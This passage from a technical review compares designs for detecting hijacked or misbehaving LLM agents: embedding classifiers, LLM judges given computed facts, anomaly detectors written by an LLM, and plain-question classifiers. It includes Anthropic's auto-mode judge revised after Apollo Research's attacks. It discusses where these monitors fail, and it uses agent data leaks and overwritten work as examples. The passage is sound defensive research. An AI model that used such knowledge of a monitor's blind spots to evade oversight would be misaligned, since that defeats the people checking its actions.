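The data may also make the embeddings look better than they are. One generator produced all the traces, and a lookup based on the identities in them separates attacked traces from safe ones with 86% accuracy. A classifier can use this shortcut through the embeddings but not through the recipient features, which ignore names. DriftNet's test data also has a far higher share of attacks than an operator would normally see, 45.0% according to *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026).

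*What Standard Evaluations Hide* also tests a joint design without a pretrained model. A recurrent network takes as input the sequence of tool names and ten behavioural features, such as the share of calls that write something. All unknown tools share one code, so the network can't distinguish them by name, but the ten features don't depend on names.

Other agent studies give only partial evidence of what combining the two kinds of features adds. Zavrak reported no result for the joint mode mentioned earlier. Shi and colleagues found that behavioural features helped a classifier that also used text features, but the text features were word counts rather than embeddings.

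### Computed facts in a judge's prompt

Developers can also write hand-built features out as text and give them to a language model. Yan and colleagues do this for VISTA-Guard, the detector for deceptive tools described earlier. The model's input contains the number of warnings and mismatches in the trial calls, the tool's name, its argument names and the number of high-impact terms in the proposed call. They replace long values and identifiers with placeholders so that the model can't memorise them. This could also hide an address like Omar's, so the summary is better suited to detecting deceptive tools than misdirected emails.

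Auto mode provides the best evidence that computed facts help a judge. After Apollo Research's attacks, Anthropic changed the judge mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Code now checks whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted. The same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes, and the command's text may not show which it is. The judge also receives the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work.

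On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. One would expect this kind of gain from adding domain features to a pretrained model, but Anthropic also added rules about how the agent may share different kinds of data, and doesn't report separate results for the two changes. The attacks were artificial, and there is no figure for the effect on false alarms.

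### Detectors written by a language model

A language model can also write the feature code without being used when that code runs. Berghaus (2026), in *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, tested this on time series, such as sensor readings and server measurements, rather than agent traces. Claude Opus 4.8 started with a simple detector and repeatedly edited the code, ran it and read the score. It tried roughly 100 versions in each session, which lasted about an hour. The scores came from artificial anomalies inserted into training data, so the search needed no real labels.

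The detector for single series describes each short window with 19 numbers, including how its energy is split between low and high frequencies. It then measures how far these numbers are from those of normal windows, accounting for which numbers usually vary together. The detector uses no neural network and takes about 5 microseconds per time step on one processor core.

Berghaus scored the detector with VUS-PR, a measure of precision and recall that tolerates small timing errors and runs from 0 to 100. The detector averaged 53.9 across 11 datasets, while the closest published methods scored at most 35.0. The score fell to 28.4 when a standard set of time-series features replaced the new ones and the distance rule stayed the same, so the choice of features accounts for most of the result.

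The lead over Time-RCD, a pretrained anomaly detector, was much smaller. Time-RCD's published results average 50.6 over the same 11 datasets. On a second benchmark, the simple clustering method K-means had higher precision than the new detector on single series. The results also depended on which model wrote the code. Detectors written by GPT 5.6 Terra and MiniMax-2.5 did clearly worse on single series.

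The method would suit the numeric parts of an agent trace, such as durations and response sizes, but it is less clear whether it would work for permissions. Berghaus notes that the detector may miss anomalies unlike the artificial ones used in the search. If a developer never included an email to an unauthorised colleague among the artificial anomalies, they would have no reason to expect the resulting code to catch one.

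### Plain questions answered by a model

In the remaining design, people choose questions in plain language, a language model answers them for each trace, and a simple classifier combines the answers. For session A, the questions might be whether the email contains internal information, whether it goes outside the company and whether the recipient lacks the user's approval. A rule could flag the session if all three answers are yes.

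*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) uses classifiers of this form to describe which texts a person considers unsafe. The features are concepts present in the text, such as offensive language. One version adds up non-negative weights for these concepts, and the other flags a text if any of its rules applies. Both treat a text as safe unless some concept counts against it. Neither uses the absence of a concept as a feature, because a text is not unsafe merely for lacking something like a restaurant recommendation. "The model refuses" and "the model complies" are therefore separate features.

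Like Parallax's pair of classifiers, the any-rule version accumulates false positives. If each of 20 rules wrongly applies to 1% of safe traces, the combined false positive rate can reach 20%, or 18% if the errors are independent. Adding rules to cover more kinds of harm raises this rate unless the answers also become more accurate.

Only the last step of such a classifier is as transparent as the additive model in the section on auditing, although plain names make the whole classifier look that way. An auditor can read the list of questions, find harms that none of them covers and recalculate the score from the answers, but can't recalculate the model's answers by hand. If a file in session B contained the sentence "Lena no longer works here", the model might answer that Lena is outside the company, although her address is on the company's domain. The explanation would correctly list this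 answer as the cause of the flag, but the answer would be wrong.

A person who contests the flag can at least point to the wrong answer, which is easier than disputing an embedding, and the operator can correct that answer without retraining. As with any LLM judge, the answers may vary between runs, so the operator has to store them to reproduce the original decision. Changing one sentence in a trace could alter several answers, so predicting the effect of a change also requires running the model again.

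Code written by a language model doesn't have this problem once the code no longer changes, because it gives the same value for the same input every time. An auditor can also read how the code computes that value, although judging a measure of how evenly energy is spread across rhythms takes more expertise than judging a recipient's address.

Developers can limit the uncertainty by using code to check every fact it can, such as the recipient's domain, and asking a model only about matters like consent. Given auto mode's misses, it may help to ask the model about danger and permission separately, so that a reviewer can see which answer was wrong. Developers could also require the model to quote the user's words whenever it says the user gave permission. Code can check that the quotation appears in the user's messages, but a person may still have to decide whether "clean up the PR" covers overwriting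 a colleague's work.
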